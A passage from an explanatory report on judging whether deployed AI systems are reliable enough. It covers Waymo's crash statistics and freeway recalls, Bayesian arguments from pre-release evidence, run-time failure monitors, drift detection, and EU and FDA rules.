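Chance can't explain these differences. Even for the three most serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected count runs only from 0.6 to 8.8. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there.

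The comparison group is a bigger source of doubt than chance. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, including those who are drunk, tired, distracted or driving old cars. This shows what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car with automatic braking. Waymo says it can't make that comparison because nobody publishes the mileage of taxi drivers or of unimpaired drivers.

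Human crashes also go unreported more often. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% are never reported to police and raises the human rate to account for them. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The choice of area has a large effect on the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rates are fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Most of the difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes from the human rates.

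The company analyses its own record, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. None of these objections can easily explain such large reductions on city streets. But the human rates exclude freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover freeway driving.

### Using evidence from before release

Waiting for 30,000 uses without a failure seems wasteful if developers already have good reasons to think a system is reliable. They can take those reasons into account with the conservative Bayesian inference of Zhao and colleagues.

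Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most b, and the evidence from development gives engineers a confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, a stricter value. The least favourable spread of beliefs that fits these claims puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, and the rest just above b, where a system that misses the target is most likely to produce a clean record anyway. After n clean uses,

P(rate ≤ b) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

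If b is 1 in 10,000, ε is 1 in 100,000 and θ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 8,300 clean uses instead of 30,000. If θ is only 50%, it takes about 32,700, so weak prior evidence saves nothing. (The two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing, since one is a degree of belief and the other describes how often a method works.)

The saving depends on the 90%, which engineers usually have to reach partly by judgement. This simple form of the argument also stops working after a single failure, because the least favourable spread then puts the whole of θ at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. Engineers then have to add another claim, such as a failure rate that they are sure the system cannot go below.

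### What happens to the evidence after an update

A clean record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to data, parameters or surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. The copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds gave different predictions for 16% of ordinary images.

For a classifier, developers can carry some evidence over. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

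new error ≤ old error + share of inputs on which the versions disagree.

Suppose the old version answered 30,000 recorded inputs correctly, and the new one gives a different answer to 0.5% of them. On that information alone, the new version's error rate could be as high as 51 in 10,000. People need to check only the 150 answers that changed. If all 150 are acceptable, the new version has also made no errors on the 30,000 inputs.

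This works much less well for a car, because a different steering decision leads to a different situation from the one on the recording, so developers have to rely on simulation or new miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover several cities and an expanding service, and its fleet has included more than one generation of the driving system. Waymo says its safety performance remained "robust" although its operating environment changed substantially. If so, pooling the miles is reasonable for common kinds of crash. But three serious crashes are too few to show whether the latest software is as good as earlier versions.

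### Monitors that run alongside the model

An audit measures errors after they happen, while a *run-time monitor* is meant to detect problems as the system works, so that the system can decline to answer, slow down or alert a person. Some monitors use the model's confidence. Others measure how far an input is from the training examples, or estimate how probable it is under the training distribution.

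Declining to answer, or *abstaining*, lowers the error on the remaining inputs. If the road-scene classifier abstains on the tenth of scenes where it is least confident, its error falls from 13% on all scenes to 8% on those it still classifies. The car still has to do something when the classifier abstains, and stopping in traffic has its own dangers. Developers should therefore report the share of inputs the classifier answers as well as its error on them.

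Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Only about 15% of its alarms will be correct, and it will miss one unfamiliar input in ten.

Dietterich shows why some unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. In one experiment, a network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then received images from the other four. Many of the new images lay among the familiar ones in the network's feature space. A monitor that measures distances in that space can't detect these images, because the network never learned the features that would separate them.

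A monitor's alarm threshold can itself stop working after a distribution shift. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied SAFE, a monitor for robots that follow written instructions. SAFE predicts from a robot's internal activity whether its current attempt will fail. Its threshold is set by *conformal prediction*, which controls the rate of certain errors as long as the data used to set the threshold resemble the data in use. The researchers changed the conditions, for instance by adding clutter, introducing new objects or rewording instructions. Their own version of the monitor, SAFECAST, adds deliberately altered attempts to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold.

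The table gives F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds. An F1 score combines the share of failures that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Robot model | Flag every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

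SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row, but for π₀ on the real robot, both had lower F1 scores than an alarm that is always on. Such an alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the attempts failed. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that either monitor would catch most of π₀'s failures on that robot.

Other monitors check for departures from the operational design domain. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, give the example of an automated insulin pump that relies on patients to announce their meals. If a patient eats without announcing the meal, the pump is working in conditions its designers may never have tested. The researchers try to detect these meals from the relation between glucose and insulin. They turned data on 55 snacks from five patients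 into about 1,555 images of meals, roughly 28 per snack, so the evidence is closer to 55 examples than to 1,555.

Detecting a problem also helps only if the system then responds correctly. In April 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The slowing suggests that the cars had detected something. While it worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service, in effect shrinking the operational design domain.

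### Drift in inputs and a rise in error

*Drift detection* compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when the input distribution, P(x), has changed. It needs no labels, but it measures changes in P(x) rather than changes in error.

A drift detector can flag changes that don't affect operational error. With a million images in each sample, a change in average brightness of one two-hundredth of a standard deviation is statistically significant, but it would probably make no difference to the classifier. The detector would also miss the effect of a new speed limit on unsigned streets, because the photographs would stay the same.

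A drift alarm is a reason to label a fresh sample from the inputs that changed. The team should continue its random audit even without an alarm.

### A failure that returned after a fix

Waymo's freeway service shows how a failure can persist through both pre-release testing and a recall. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company normally expands only after closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

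In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past the signs that closed the ramps. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

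In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department noted that the latest incidents had happened after corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country.

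On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. The remedy for closed lanes was still unfinished, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

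Waymo says that the failures at freeway closures caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not have appeared in its crash rates, even if the comparison with human drivers had included freeways. A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled wrongly, which requires counting every closure they encountered.

Developers could also use that count to work out how much evidence they need to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose the cars had been entering one closure in 1,000. After the fix, 3,000 closures without a failure would show only that the rate was now below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 closures without a failure, or five months for a fleet that encounters 200 a day.

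In another case, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator is now examining whether the software fix failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it was in place.

### What regulators require

California's order lifts the freeway ban once Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but it doesn't specify a failure rate. Most monitoring rules also don't set an acceptable level of error, though they require companies to collect evidence. A US federal order requires operators of automated driving systems to report their crashes, including minor ones. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rates from these reports only because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage.

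The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them. The Act sets no maximum operational error and doesn't require a random audit.

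These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, generally within 30 days. These reports don't include how often the devices were used, so they can't by themselves give an incident rate. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices plan how they will monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure that performance and detect its decline.

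The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a model and how they will test each one. Once the agency authorises the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to fix a model after an audit finds problems, but the safety of the changes depends on whether the planned tests would detect a new version that performs worse in use.
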